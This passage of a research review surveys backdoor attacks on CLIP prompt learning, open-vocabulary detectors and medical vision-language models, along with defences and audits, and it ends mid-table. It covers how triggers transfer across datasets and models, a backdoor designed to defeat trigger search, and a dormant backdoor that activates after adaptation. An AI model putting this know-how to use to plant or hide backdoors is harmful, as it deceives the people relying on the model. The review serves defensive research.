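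| DTD | 44.4% | 45.7% | 45.0% | 99.77% | 96.93% |
| EuroSAT | 47.5% | 45.4% | 45.1% | 100% | 97.73% |
| UCF101 | 66.7% | 68.2% | 68.2% | 100% | 99.47% |
| Mean | 65.0% | 65.7% | 65.3% | 99.98% | 98.98% |

The trigger fails on about one image in 100 in the last column, but on only one in 4,000 after adaptation on ImageNet. The trigger works slightly better on the other datasets than on ImageNet's test images, where the ASR is 99.93%.

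For many of these tasks, a user would have little reason to choose the backdoored prompt. BadCLIP's average accuracy is 0.3 points above plain CLIP's, but the whole lead comes from SUN397, where it gains more than four points. It averages 0.2 points below plain CLIP on the other nine datasets. Plain CLIP is more accurate than both BadCLIP and clean CoCoOp on EuroSAT's satellite images, so a careful user would reject the backdoored prompt that achieves perfect ASR there.

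The attacker had also seen some of the classes before. ImageNet includes many of the dog breeds in OxfordPets and many of the everyday objects in Caltech101. It also shares pizza, guacamole and ice cream with Food101, although Bai and colleagues describe the two datasets' categories as totally different. But the overlap can't explain the result, because the trigger worked just as well on EuroSAT's satellite images, and ImageNet has no such classes.

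Results varied more across datasets in *BadCLIP++* (2026), which, despite its name, describes an attack on CLIP's pretraining rather than on prompts. Its tests on other datasets used a new classifier trained on top of the poisoned model. Its proxy for ASR was 87% on CIFAR-100 and 73% on OxfordPets.

### Why is the ASR higher on other datasets?

The two tests differ in several ways at once. Here they are for EuroSAT, assuming that Bai and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and EuroSAT's full list of names, as their clean accuracies suggest:

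| | Adapted on half of EuroSAT | Adapted on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 80 | 16,000 |
| Classes in training | 5 | 1,000 |
| Target class | annual crop | tench |
| Names to choose from in the test | 6 | 11 |
| ASR | 97.73% | 100% |

Of these factors, only the number of training images has direct evidence. On three datasets, ASR rose with the number of images per class. The two lowest ASRs on the unseen half of the classes, for textures and satellite images, also come from two of the three smallest training sets. But there is no clear trend above about 800 images. The ASR on unseen classes was 99.9% for flowers, with about 800 training images, and 99.4% for ImageNet, with 8,000.

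The variety of classes used for adaptation may matter more than the number of images. In ImageNet's usual order, about 400 of the first 500 classes are animals and most of the other 500 are objects. An attacker who adapts on the first half therefore learns the trigger mainly from animals, and the tester then tries it mainly on objects. Adapting on all 1,000 classes covers both. A tester could separate the effect of variety from that of quantity by comparing adaptation on 16 images from each of 1,000 classes with adaptation on 160 images from each of 100 classes, since both use 16,000 images.

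The list of class names is longer in the cross-dataset test than for the unseen halves, and extra names can only lower the ASR, so list length can't explain the gain over the unseen halves. A shorter list might explain why the trigger works better on other datasets than on ImageNet, where the model must choose tench over 999 other names, including several fish.

The target's name is a more promising explanation. A trigger that moves a picture toward "annual crop" may move it almost as far toward similar names in EuroSAT's unseen half, such as "permanent crop". No name on EuroSAT's list resembles "tench". This explanation would be easy to test, because BadCLIP's loss uses the target's name but doesn't require pictures of it. An attacker could adapt CLIP on the same 80 EuroSAT images with "tench" as the target. If the ASR on the unseen half rose to nearly 100%, the name would account for most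 of the gap.

The trigger might also fool a clean model more often, because noise that works on 16,000 varied pictures is closer to a universal adversarial pattern than noise that works on 80 satellite images. This too is untested. Bai and colleagues compared fixed and image-conditioned prompts only within datasets, so it is unclear whether image-conditioning matters when the attacker has all of ImageNet.

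No independent study has repeated the cross-dataset result either. Jindal and colleagues write that BadCLIP's triggers "transfer well across domains", but their evidence is the attack success rate on unseen classes from the same datasets.

### The same classes in a different style

To change the domain while keeping the classes, Bai and colleagues tested the ImageNet prompt on four variants of ImageNet:

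| Variant | What the images are | ACC, clean CoCoOp | ACC, BadCLIP | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs of the same classes | 64.1% | 63.9% | 100% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | drawings | 48.8% | 48.5% | 99.70% |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that classifiers often get wrong | 50.6% | 49.7% | 100% |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 76.2% | 75.3% | 99.97% |

This test shows that a model can be poor at a task and still respond to the trigger almost perfectly. BadCLIP misclassifies more than half of the sketches, but the trigger fails on only 0.3% of them. Those failures may occur because white paper already has the highest pixel value, so an image file can't store the part of the trigger that would brighten it. The test isn't evidence about unseen classes, because the attacker had examples of every class.

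Changes of style did far more damage in Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*. They studied models that write text about images and learn from examples of instructions and answers. The backdoor makes such a model answer "banana". The attacker's training pictures were restyled by an image generator to resemble Expressionism or Realism, and 5% of the examples were poisoned. The test pictures were ordinary photographs. These are the attack success rates on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

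| Attack | Trigger | ASR after Expressionist training | ASR after Realist training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | pattern over the whole image | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| DualKey | pattern optimised on the model | 97.4% | 39.9% |
| LowFrequency | smooth changes across the image | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| InputAware | different pattern for each image | 32.7% | 7.5% |
| BadNets | small patch | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| WaNet | slight warp | 0.8% | 0.9% |

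Clean performance gives no hint of these differences. The score for captions of untriggered pictures stayed between 81 and 85 for every attack.

Liang and colleagues conclude that triggers generalise better if they are distinctive and don't depend on a particular model or kind of data. Blended fits this rule, and it transferred well to unseen classes in tests by Jindal and colleagues, where WaNet lost about 11 points. BadCLIP is an exception, because its trigger is barely visible and depends on CLIP's own gradients. BadNets is also an exception, because its patch is the same for every model and picture, yet it failed under both styles. It recovered when the attacker mixed in some unaltered pictures, and with Expressionist training it still worked well when 90% of the pictures were restyled. The patch was therefore adequate, but the model had learned to associate it with the style of the training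 pictures.

Liang and colleagues measure generalisation with ASR-G, the share of an attack's original ASR that remains after the change of domain, with a maximum of 1. (Their printed formula swaps the two rates, but the reported values fit this description.) Because ASR-G is a ratio, it doesn't show how often an attack succeeds. An attack that works 5% of the time in both domains scores 1, so ASR-G needs to be read alongside the two underlying rates.

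Other studies of such models also switched datasets without holding out classes. In *MTAttack*, triggers optimised on Flickr-30K, a dataset of captioned photographs, worked about as well on COCO. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) tested transfer in both directions between VQAv2 and GQA, two datasets of questions about images. The backdoor transferred much better from GQA to VQAv2 than the reverse, so testing only one direction would have been misleading.

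### Moving a finished prompt to another model

Bai and colleagues also attacked other pretrained models. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, BadCLIP's combined ASR for seen and unseen classes was above 99% on three datasets. On human actions, it was 98.8% and 99.9% for two versions of OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP. These results show that the method works on several models, but they don't show that a finished backdoor can be moved between models, because Bai and colleagues learned a new prompt and trigger for each one.

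Khan and colleagues tested that in *BAPLe++*. They used an attack from Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, which learns fixed prompts and faint noise together and adds a small visible patch to the image. Khan and colleagues learned the prompt and noise on one medical model, the source, and applied them unchanged to another, the receiver. If $p_s$ and $\delta_s$ are the prompt and trigger from the source, and $p_r$ and $\delta_r$ are those learned on the receiver, their two metrics are

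$$\text{CAD}=\text{ACC}_r(p_r)-\text{ACC}_r(p_s)$$

$$\text{BAD}=\text{ASR}_r(p_r,\delta_r)-\text{ASR}_r(p_s,\delta_s)$$

Clean Accuracy Difference (CAD) is the clean accuracy lost by using the source's prompt instead of one made for the receiver. Backdoor Accuracy Difference (BAD) is the corresponding loss of ASR. If an attack made for the receiver succeeds 99% of the time and one moved from the source succeeds 92%, BAD is 0.07.

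Although the study covers four models and six datasets, Khan and colleagues moved prompts only within two pairs of models, one for chest X-rays and one for tissue slides. They report CAD and BAD in a chart, but their tables give the ASR of attacks made directly on each model, which is the starting point for BAD:

| Dataset | Images | ASR on first model | ASR on second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | chest X-rays | MedCLIP, 99.6% | BioMedCLIP, 100% |
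| RSNA18 | chest X-rays | MedCLIP, 99.5% | BioMedCLIP, 99.9% |
| MIMIC | chest X-rays | MedCLIP, 99.1% | BioMedCLIP, 99.6% |
| Kather | tissue slides | PLIP, 98.2% | QuiltNet, 95.5% |
| PanNuke | tissue slides | PLIP, 96.4% | QuiltNet, 90.5% |
| DigestPath | tissue slides | PLIP, 96.8% | QuiltNet, 82.0% |

When the backdoor was transferred from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, BAD was below 0.1, so the backdoor still worked on roughly 90% of X-rays or more. It weakened considerably in the opposite direction. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, backdoors transferred about equally well in both directions, with the largest loss on Kather and almost none on DigestPath. Transfer worked much better here than in the episodic tests, where poisoned support sets made for one network did no better than the floor on another.

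The asymmetry may depend more on the model receiving the trigger than on the trigger's source. BioMedCLIP seems easy to backdoor. Even the simple BadNets patch, used with prompt learning on each model separately, averaged 97% on BioMedCLIP and only 39% on MedCLIP. A trigger from any source might therefore work well on BioMedCLIP. Testing the MedCLIP trigger on BioMedCLIP with a clean prompt would show how much of the effect depends on the backdoored prompt.

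A low BAD can also make a damaged model look like a successful transfer. On DigestPath, BAD was near zero, but the moved prompt had lost a good deal of clean accuracy, as measured by CAD. If a task has only two answers, such as tumour or no tumour, every mistake on an image from outside the target class counts as a successful attack. A model with 60% accuracy on those images would have an ASR of 40% without any trigger. A tester should therefore also measure how often the moved prompt gives the target answer on clean images.

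These results don't cover new classes, because the source and the receiver had the same classes in every test. BAPLe uses fixed prompts, the kind that failed on unseen classes in Bai and colleagues' comparison. A prompt could plausibly still work after a change of model but fail when a hospital adds a diagnosis to the list. Khan and colleagues also didn't move a prompt from an X-ray model to a tissue model, although they give MedCLIP and PLIP as examples of the different models that institutions might use.

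The number of examples an attacker needs may also differ in medicine. With PLIP on Kather, which has nine classes, Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues report that BAPLe's ASR was 0.8% with two examples per class, 53.5% with four and 99.9% with 32. BadCLIP did far better on everyday images with one example per class, but it trains on a triggered copy of every image, while BAPLe poisons only 5% of the training images. Two examples per class make 18 images, and 5% of 18 is less than one, so the two-shot model may not have been trained on any triggered images. The ASR varied little with the choice of target, ranging from 96.9% to 99.9% across all nine classes.

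### Detectors that accept any category name

An open-vocabulary detector draws boxes around objects that the user names in text, so it suits a test on unseen categories. Raj and Arora (2026) attacked one such detector, Grounding DINO, in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*. Their method, TrAP, learns prompts for the model's image and text parts, along with a small patch that the attacker places on an object. However, they tuned and tested each model on the same categories, so they did not test the attack on unseen ones.

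| Dataset | Categories | Test images | ASR, text prompts only | ASR, TrAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 5 | 250 | 8% | 79% |
| Aquarium | 7 | 127 | 7% | 88% |
| Aerial Drone | 5 | 15 | 28% | 83% |
| Shellfish | 3 | 116 | 15% | 75% |
| Thermal | 2 | 41 | 33% | 92% |
| Mushrooms | 2 | 5 | 0% | 100% |

The text-only attack, which uses image-conditioned prompts like BadCLIP's, mostly failed. BadCLIP's success therefore doesn't necessarily extend to detectors, although the small patch may have contributed to the failure as much as the type of model did. On GLIP, another detector, a different kind of text prompt reached at least 63% on five of the six datasets without image prompts.

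Raj and Arora changed the name of the target, which is a mild version of giving the model a new list of class names. They had tuned the backdoor with the target "Bus". The ASR fell from 79% to 71% when the user typed "Buses" instead, to 49% with "Omnibus", and to 4% with "A Bus". If CLIP prompts are equally sensitive, the cross-dataset results depend on the tester adding exactly the name that the attacker used.

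Under the new name, "A Bus", the trigger still cut the detector's overall accuracy score from 62.9 on clean images to 29.4 on triggered ones. The patch covers too little of each object to explain this drop, since it barely changed the text-only model's score. The detector had mostly stopped calling the objects buses but still wasn't detecting them correctly, which ASR alone doesn't show.

### What a cross-dataset table should include

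Bai and colleagues report results for each dataset separately and exclude ImageNet, the source dataset, from the mean. Including it would have doubled BadCLIP's lead over plain CLIP from 0.3 to 0.6 points, because the prompt gains four points on the dataset it was trained on.

Separate rows also let readers catch mistakes. For the four ImageNet variants, the printed average for plain CLIP is 55.96%, but the rows average 57.18%, which cuts BadCLIP's lead from 3.4 points to 2.2. Liang and colleagues report a mean ASR-G of 0.682 for their attack, MABA, and 0.318 for BadNets, but the six results behind each mean average 0.61 and 0.27. More importantly, MABA scores about 0.8 on two of the three models and below 0.3 on the third, BLIP-2, so neither 0.682 nor 0.61 describes any of the models well.

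Interpreting small differences in accuracy, such as BadCLIP's 0.3-point lead, requires knowing the spread between runs, which Bai and colleagues don't report. Raj and Arora report it, but a small spread doesn't make up for having too few test images. Their ASR on mushrooms was 100% in all three runs, but on only five test images. In one example they show, the model gives the target's name to the other kind of mushroom without any trigger, so part of the 100% may be ordinary error.

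The reference model should be a clean model adapted in the same way as the backdoored one. *BackdoorVLM* uses the original model before fine-tuning, so its comparison mixes the effects of the attack and the fine-tuning. Khan and colleagues reran BAPLe but took the clean-prompt accuracies from the 2024 paper. This probably matters little for X-rays, where the accuracies in their rerun were within two points of the original ones. For BadCLIP, a tester could adapt a clean CoCoOp prompt on the same 16,000 ImageNet images, add "tench" to each list of names, and test the model on the triggered images. That one model would provide the missing ASR floor for all ten datasets.

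## Do defences and audits work on both seen and unseen classes?

Hardly anyone has checked. Studies of defences usually report a single attack success rate (ASR) after treatment, measured on the classes that supplied the clean examples. The BadCLIP paper is an exception. Bai and colleagues tried three defences against their own attack on Caltech101 and measured both halves of the classes:

| Defence | ACC, seen | ASR, seen | ACC, unseen | ASR, unseen |
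|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| CleanCLIP | 97.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 97.5% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| FT-SAM | 96.1% | 99.1% | 95.5% | 97.8% |

All three defences continue training on clean data. CleanCLIP adds an objective that trains the image side and the text side separately, to break the link between trigger and target. FT-SAM favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly. Only CleanCLIP made a noticeable difference, but the trigger still worked on nearly nine images in ten.

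CleanCLIP lowered the ASR by 12.6 points on unseen classes and 10.5 on seen ones, but a two-point difference on one dataset is too small to show that it protects unseen classes better. More surprisingly, all three defences raised clean accuracy on unseen classes by about two points, to above plain CLIP's 94.0%. Bai and colleagues don't say which clean images the defences used. If these included images from the unseen half, the defender had seen classes that the attacker had not.

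Three other defences also failed on Caltech101, though Bai and colleagues don't report these results separately for seen and unseen classes. Neural Cleanse, which searches a model for a small hidden patch, gave the backdoored model a score well below its alarm threshold. A pruning method removed the backdoor only by ruining accuracy on clean images. TeCo, which tries to detect triggered images as they arrive, had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.

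### Why the unseen half needs its own test

A customer usually has clean images of only the classes they asked for, so a defence learns from those classes alone. Suppose a customer with the EuroSAT satellite images retrains a suspicious prompt on its five seen classes. Training corrects the model whenever it confuses a forest or a highway with "annual crop", the attack's target class. But the training data has no river images, and "river" is not among the class names the model can choose from. The trigger might stop working on forests but still make the model label rivers as "annual crop".

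When Bai and colleagues planted a backdoor with fixed prompts, it worked on 95% of images from seen classes but only 2% of images from unseen ones. There is no reason to assume that removing a backdoor carries over to unseen classes more reliably than planting one does.

The defence may also reduce accuracy on unseen classes. Retraining a prompt on 16 images per class is a form of few-shot adaptation, and CoOp lost 11 points on unseen classes that way without any attack. A tester therefore needs to measure clean accuracy and ASR on both seen and unseen classes after the defence, and to set a separate limit on lost accuracy for each. Applying the same defence to a clean model would show how much of any loss comes from the defence.

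### Searching a finished model for a trigger

CLIP-Inspector, the detector that Jindal and colleagues developed, doesn't need any images from the customer's task. The auditor gets the finished model with all its weights, a list of classes that might be the target, and 1,000 unlabelled images of other things. For each class $c$ on the list, the auditor looks for one faint noise pattern $\delta$ that makes the model assign all these images to $c$. The search minimises

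$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\Big[\,l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}\,l_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where $l_k$ is the cosine similarity between the image and class $k$. The loss is low when class $c$ beats its strongest rival by a wide margin. The noise must stay within the same limit as BadCLIP's own trigger.

After 32 steps, the auditor tries the pattern on images held back from the search. A backdoored target class should stand out in two ways, with a high ASR and a low average loss. CLIP-Inspector converts both to standard scores, which give the distance from the mean of all the classes in standard deviations, and combines them:

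$$S(c)=z_{\text{ASR}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

It then standardises these combined scores in turn and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

Jindal and colleagues compared the detector with Neural Cleanse and a newer method, Pixel Backdoor, on their 10 clean and 40 backdoored models. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model has a higher top score than a randomly chosen clean one.

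| Method | AUROC | Target classes found, out of 40 | Other classes flagged | Time for 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 | 37 | 3 | under 1 hour |
| Pixel Backdoor | 0.687 | 24 | 55 | 8 hours |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.495 | 4 | 140 | 6 hours |

The two older methods look for triggers that change few pixels, but three of the four attacks change the whole picture. The methods' poor results here are therefore not evidence of how well they find a small patch.

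CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. Flagging every model would have been right for the 40 backdoored ones, so the results on the ten clean models are especially important. It wrongly flagged one of those ten, the aircraft model, but with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. It missed two backdoored models, WaNet on textures and BadCLIP on satellite images. The counts also imply that it flagged the WaNet model for satellite images because of the wrong class.

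The search works with unrelated images because these backdoors respond to almost any picture, including pictures of unseen classes. Images from the task helped only a little. For BadCLIP, the recovered pattern worked on 98.6% of images when the auditor used task images and on 95.3% with unrelated ones. The number of images mattered more. When the auditor used 100 unrelated images instead of 1,000, the average fell to 60%, and the rate for human actions fell from 84% to 1%.

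For three datasets, the auditor's list included every class from the seen and unseen halves. The recovered BadCLIP pattern worked on 99.6% of unrelated images for satellite classes, 97.2% for pets and 80.4% for textures. This is close to the missing measurement of ASR with all seen and unseen names on one list. It suggests that the target can outscore both groups at once, although the test used the auditor's pattern and images from neither half.

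### Where the audit can fail

The list of candidates always included the real target. On ImageNet, Jindal and colleagues checked 50 of the 1,000 classes, and a random choice of 50 would include the target only one time in 20. An auditor who didn't know the target would have to scan all 1,000, which would take up to 20 hours at the same speed. That is practical for a customer checking their own list of classes. It is harder for someone who downloads a public prompt, because the attacker's target could be any name.

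Short class lists cause a different problem, because the highest of $n$ standard scores can never exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$. This maximum is 7 with 50 classes, 3 with ten and about 1.7 with four, so CLIP-Inspector cannot flag any model with four classes. It could flag a model with five classes only if the four lower scores were identical. Many medical tasks have five or fewer classes.

The ceiling may explain the failure on satellite images. The recovered pattern for the BadCLIP model worked 99.6% of the time, yet the detector didn't flag the model. Suppose noise also worked 60% of the time for four of the other nine classes and 10% of the time for the remaining five. The target's standard score for ASR would then be 1.95, just below the threshold. Jindal and colleagues attribute the failure to classes that are hard to tell apart, which fits this explanation, since it is easy to push an image from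 one class into a similar one. An auditor who also looked at the raw ASR would still have had reason to suspect the model.

Long lists have the opposite problem. If the scores of 50 clean classes followed a bell curve, the highest would exceed 2 about two times in three. False alarms were much rarer than that, so either the scores don't follow a bell curve or another rule was also applied. Jindal and colleagues mention one such rule for the variant of BadCLIP that responds only to the exact trigger. They disregard the score for human actions because the recovered pattern worked less than half the time.

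That variant is a useful test because its designers meant it to defeat the search. The paper counts eight of ten models as detected. Applying the 50% rule to every model would reduce the count to seven, because the pattern for textures worked only 32% of the time. The auditor's pattern often worked better than the attacker's. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 99% of unrelated images, while the attacker's trigger succeeded on 72% of images from seen classes and 53% from unseen ones. These rates come from different images, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the attacker's ASR may understate how exposed such a model is, because anyone with access to the weights could run the same search.

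### Repairing a model with the recovered trigger

Once CLIP-Inspector flags a suspect class, the defender can add the recovered pattern to clean labelled images, keep the correct labels, and train the model a little further. Jindal and colleagues compared this repair with three controls that use the same kind of training. All averages are over ten datasets, and the first column of results also averages over five attacks, including the exact-trigger variant.

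| What the defender trains on | ASR, all attacks | ASR, BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (no repair) | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| clean images | 64.6% | 85.2% |
| images with random noise | 52.7% | 73.3% |
| images with a pattern recovered for the wrong class | 47.0% | 60.3% |
| images with the pattern recovered for the target | 6.1% | 7.6% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one point in every row. The controls show that neither extra training nor extra noise explains the repair, which makes the result convincing, except for SIBA. Training on clean images alone reduced SIBA's ASR from 66% to 8%, so its backdoor was already fragile.

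The remaining 6% may be mostly harmless. If the count includes images of the target class, a perfectly repaired model would still average about 4% on the seen halves of these datasets, because it would recognise those images correctly. The averages also seem to cover all 40 models from the main test, including the two that the audit missed, which a customer who trusted the audit would not have repaired.

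Jindal and colleagues don't give results for unseen classes after repair. They describe the test images as coming from outside the task, but the accuracies before repair match their seen-class averages almost exactly. For BadCLIP, accuracy before repair is 81.8%, compared with averages of 81.7% on seen classes and 68.9% on unseen ones. They therefore seem to have tested the repair on the same classes the labelled images came from.

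The backdoor in these models appears to work by producing nearly the same context for every triggered picture. If the repair breaks that response, it should help on unseen classes as well as seen ones. But the repair also retrains the network that produces the context, using only seen classes, and this could lower accuracy on unseen ones. Anyone with the repaired models could find out by running the test images from unseen classes through them.

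### When the backdoor is in the encoder

Some defences use prompts to fix a different problem, a CLIP model whose encoders were poisoned before the user received it. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) presents RVPT, which leaves the poisoned weights unchanged and adds trainable vectors to the later layers of the image encoder. The vectors are trained on 16 clean images per class. One part of the loss rewards correct answers, and the other pushes the image features away from those of the poisoned model, so that only features useful for the task should remain.

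The hardest attack tested was the other BadCLIP, by Siyuan Liang and colleagues, which poisons the encoders. On ImageNet, RVPT reduced its ASR from 99.8% to 2.8%, while CleanCLIP left it at 89.7%. RVPT nearly eliminated two simpler attacks with one clean image per class, but needed eight per class to bring this attack's ASR below 5%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that looks much like an unseen-class test. They removed the target class from the clean images and then tested with all the classes. On the pets dataset, where the target was the Samoyed, a breed of dog, the results were as follows:

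| Attack | ACC, all breeds in training | ACC, no Samoyeds in training | ASR, all breeds in training | ASR, no Samoyeds in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.6% | 86.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Blended | 88.9% | 87.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 88.5% | 86.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the defence extends to target classes it has never seen, but the accuracies suggest that the model may have almost stopped predicting the held-out class, Samoyed. Samoyeds make up about 2.7% of the test pictures, and overall accuracy fell by between 1.7 and 2.4 points. If the whole loss fell on Samoyeds, the model now misses between 60% and 90% of the ones it used to recognise. A model that rarely answers "Samoyed" will have a low ASR for that target whether or not the backdoor is still there. Accuracy on Samoyeds alone would show whether this happened, and per-class accuracy should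 always be reported with the ASR for a held-out target.

The same problem would be invisible on ImageNet, because one class in 1,000 hardly affects the average. The Liang attack had an ASR of 3.4% on ImageNet without the target class in training and 2.8% with it.

This experiment holds out the target class, whereas Bai and colleagues held out source classes, the classes of the images that carry the trigger. Nobody seems to have tested RVPT on held-out source classes. The closest evidence comes from tests on other datasets and image styles. After training on ImageNet, RVPT kept the ASR of three simpler attacks below 3% on Caltech101 and pets, but accuracy on Caltech101 was more than three points lower than with no defence. Both targets, the accordion and the Samoyed, are also ImageNet classes, so RVPT's training data included examples of them.

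The costs are clearest for the Liang attack on variants of ImageNet:

| Test images | ACC, no defence | ACC, RVPT | ASR, RVPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.3% | 61.8% | 2.8% |
| new photographs (ImageNetV2) | 53.5% | 52.5% | 3.4% |
| drawings (ImageNet-Sketch) | 40.2% | 34.1% | 1.7% |
| paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 65.5% | 57.4% | 6.8% |
| difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 30.8% | 16.8% | 12.8% |

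On ImageNet, RVPT does not appear to reduce accuracy. On the difficult photographs, it halves accuracy and lets through four times as many attacks, even though these photographs contain only seen classes. RVPT discards every feature that isn't needed to classify the training images, and may well discard features needed to classify new classes, so there is particular reason to doubt its accuracy on unseen classes.

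*Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from poisoned encoders and 16 clean images per class, but it changes the text prompts. Its method, class-wise backdoor prompt tuning (CBPT), first simulates a trigger by finding noise that moves each image toward another class. It then trains the prompts so that images with this noise are still classified correctly. Against seven attacks on ImageNet, the average ASR fell from 85.2% to 0.4%, and clean accuracy stayed at 58.9%. One image per class was enough to suppress the Liang attack.

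Kong and colleagues trained and tested on the same ImageNet classes, and their four tests on other image styles added no new classes. CBPT gives each class its own context vectors, so a user who later adds a class such as "river" would have to write its prompt by hand.

The remaining protection would then depend on the attacker's target. If the target is "banana", which had clean examples, its retrained text vector should still not match triggered pictures of rivers. If the target is "river" itself, the handwritten prompt gives the same text vector that the attacker poisoned the model to match. The image encoder still contains the backdoor, and nothing on the text side would counter it. This is a prediction based on how the method works, and leaving some classes out of the training would be a simple way to test it.

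### When the backdoor is in the prompt

DePLe, the defence that Ufaq Khan and colleagues propose in *BAPLe++*, deals with backdoored prompts for medical models. The defender learns a new prompt from a small set of clean labelled images and pushes its class vectors away from those of the suspicious prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\big\|g(t'_i)-g(t_i)\big\|^2$$

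Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual classification loss, $C$ is the number of classes, and $g(t'_i)$ and $g(t_i)$ are the text vectors of class $i$ under the old and new prompts. The experiments use 32 images per class, though the paper doesn't state separately how many the defender has. Every class serves as the target in turn, which is better than the usual single target. No class is held out.

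Before the defence, the backdoors worked on 96% of images on average. The ASRs afterwards were much more varied:

| Dataset | Images | ASR after DePLe, first model | ASR after DePLe, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | chest X-rays | MedCLIP, 5.1% | BioMedCLIP, 54.4% |
| RSNA18 | chest X-rays | MedCLIP, 33.4% | BioMedCLIP, 30.8% |
| MIMIC | chest X-rays | MedCLIP, 19.2% | BioMedCLIP, 42.5% |
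| Kather | tissue slides | PLIP, 21.2% | QuiltNet, 66.6% |
| PanNuke | tissue slides | PLIP, 46.6% | QuiltNet, 51.6% |
| DigestPath | tissue slides | PLIP, 36.9% | QuiltNet, 66.4% |

The average ASR of 40% is more likely to come from the trigger itself fooling the model, as an adversarial example would, than from a partly removed backdoor. The new prompt is trained from scratch on clean images only, and the encoders were never poisoned, so there is no obvious place left for a backdoor. These figures are therefore probably close to the ASR floor.

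QuiltNet on Kather is the strongest case. The trigger still sends two thirds of images to the target, averaged over nine targets, and ordinary errors can't explain this because the model classifies 96% of clean images correctly. The trigger combines optimised noise, twice as strong as BadCLIP's limit, with a small visible patch. If it works that often on a fresh prompt, much of the original 95.5% may not have depended on the backdoor.

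One more run could test this by discarding the suspicious prompt, learning an ordinary one from the same clean images, and measuring the ASR. Ufaq Khan and colleagues trained such a prompt and found that it lacked DePLe's gain in clean accuracy, but they don't report its ASR. If that ASR were also around 40%, keeping the old prompt as a reference would not improve security.

It would also mean that no change to the prompt can fully protect these models. Altering the image might work better. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the ASR for QuiltNet on Kather to 45%, well below DePLe's 67%, but it also reduced clean accuracy by 12 points. Defences that alter the image have an advantage for unseen classes because they don't learn from any particular class. Their effect could still differ between seen and unseen classes, so they need the same test.

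### Federated prompt learning

In federated prompt learning, a class that one participant has seen may be unseen to another. In *BadPromptFL*, Maozhen Zhang and colleagues assume that the server merges prompts without inspecting them, and they report that their attack works with several ways of merging. They also experiment with participants whose data are distributed differently. To test a defence, one could start from this set-up, give each participant its own classes, and report ASR separately for classes the malicious participants had and classes they didn't.

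SABRE-FL, by Khan, Chandio and Anwar, tries to keep malicious participants out. The server uses their small detector, trained only on image vectors from Caltech101. Participants send the vectors of their own training images, and in each round the server excludes those with the most suspicious vectors. On five other datasets, with a quarter of the participants malicious, the results were:

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, FLAME | ASR, SABRE-FL |
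|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 41.7% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| OxfordPets | 16.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| DTD | 34.8% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| FGVCAircraft | 93.9% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Food101 | 20.6% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

FLAME, an older defence, was the best of the four rival defences on every dataset except pets. Clean accuracy under SABRE-FL stayed within about 1.5 points of the undefended model's.

The detector was trained without examples from any of the five test datasets, so it carries over to new classes. Few other defences have passed a similar test. However, the main results don't show how the merged prompt behaves on classes that no participant had. The detector was also trained on triggers made the same way as the test triggers, and BadPromptFL's triggers might differ from these.

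Excluding participants can reduce accuracy on some classes, and a single accuracy figure can hide this. The server removes a fixed number of participants in each round, based on an assumed limit on how many are malicious. If there are fewer attackers than that, it removes honest participants too. If only one participant has pictures of pasture, excluding that participant makes pasture an unseen class for everyone, and accuracy on it may drop even if the average barely changes. The defence also depends on participants sending vectors from the images they trained on, but an attacker could send vectors from clean pictures instead.

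### Backdoors that wait for adaptation

Auditing a model before adapting it can also miss a backdoor. *BadBone* (Yang et al.) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until the victim learns a prompt. A user who tests the downloaded model, finds nothing and then adapts it with clean examples ends up with a working backdoor.

To detect a dormant backdoor that adaptation activates, a user can run the same triggered images through the model before and after adaptation and check whether the attack success rate (ASR) goes from low to high. The user would also have to adapt a clean model with the same examples for comparison, because learning a prompt might make any model more sensitive to a particular pattern. In practice, an auditor doesn't know the trigger, so they would have to search for one both before and after adaptation.

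CLIP-Inspector examines the finished classifier, which is the right stage. It correctly identified three models with backdoors in CLIP's image encoder, though none of those backdoors depended on a later adaptation. If a user learns a new prompt after the audit, the classifier changes and the earlier audit result no longer applies.

The same goes for a longer list of classes. Adding "river" requires no training, but the trigger can then act on a new group of pictures and has a new name to compete with. An audit of the five seen EuroSAT classes is therefore weak evidence about the model with all ten names. A scan of 50 classes takes less than an hour, so repeating it after each new prompt or class list is practical.

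### Which studies report unseen classes

The table below shows what each study's main results include. "Encoder" and "prompt" say where the attacker put the backdoor.

| Study | Defence | Backdoor in | Clean labelled images | Unseen-class ACC after defence | Unseen-class ASR after defence |
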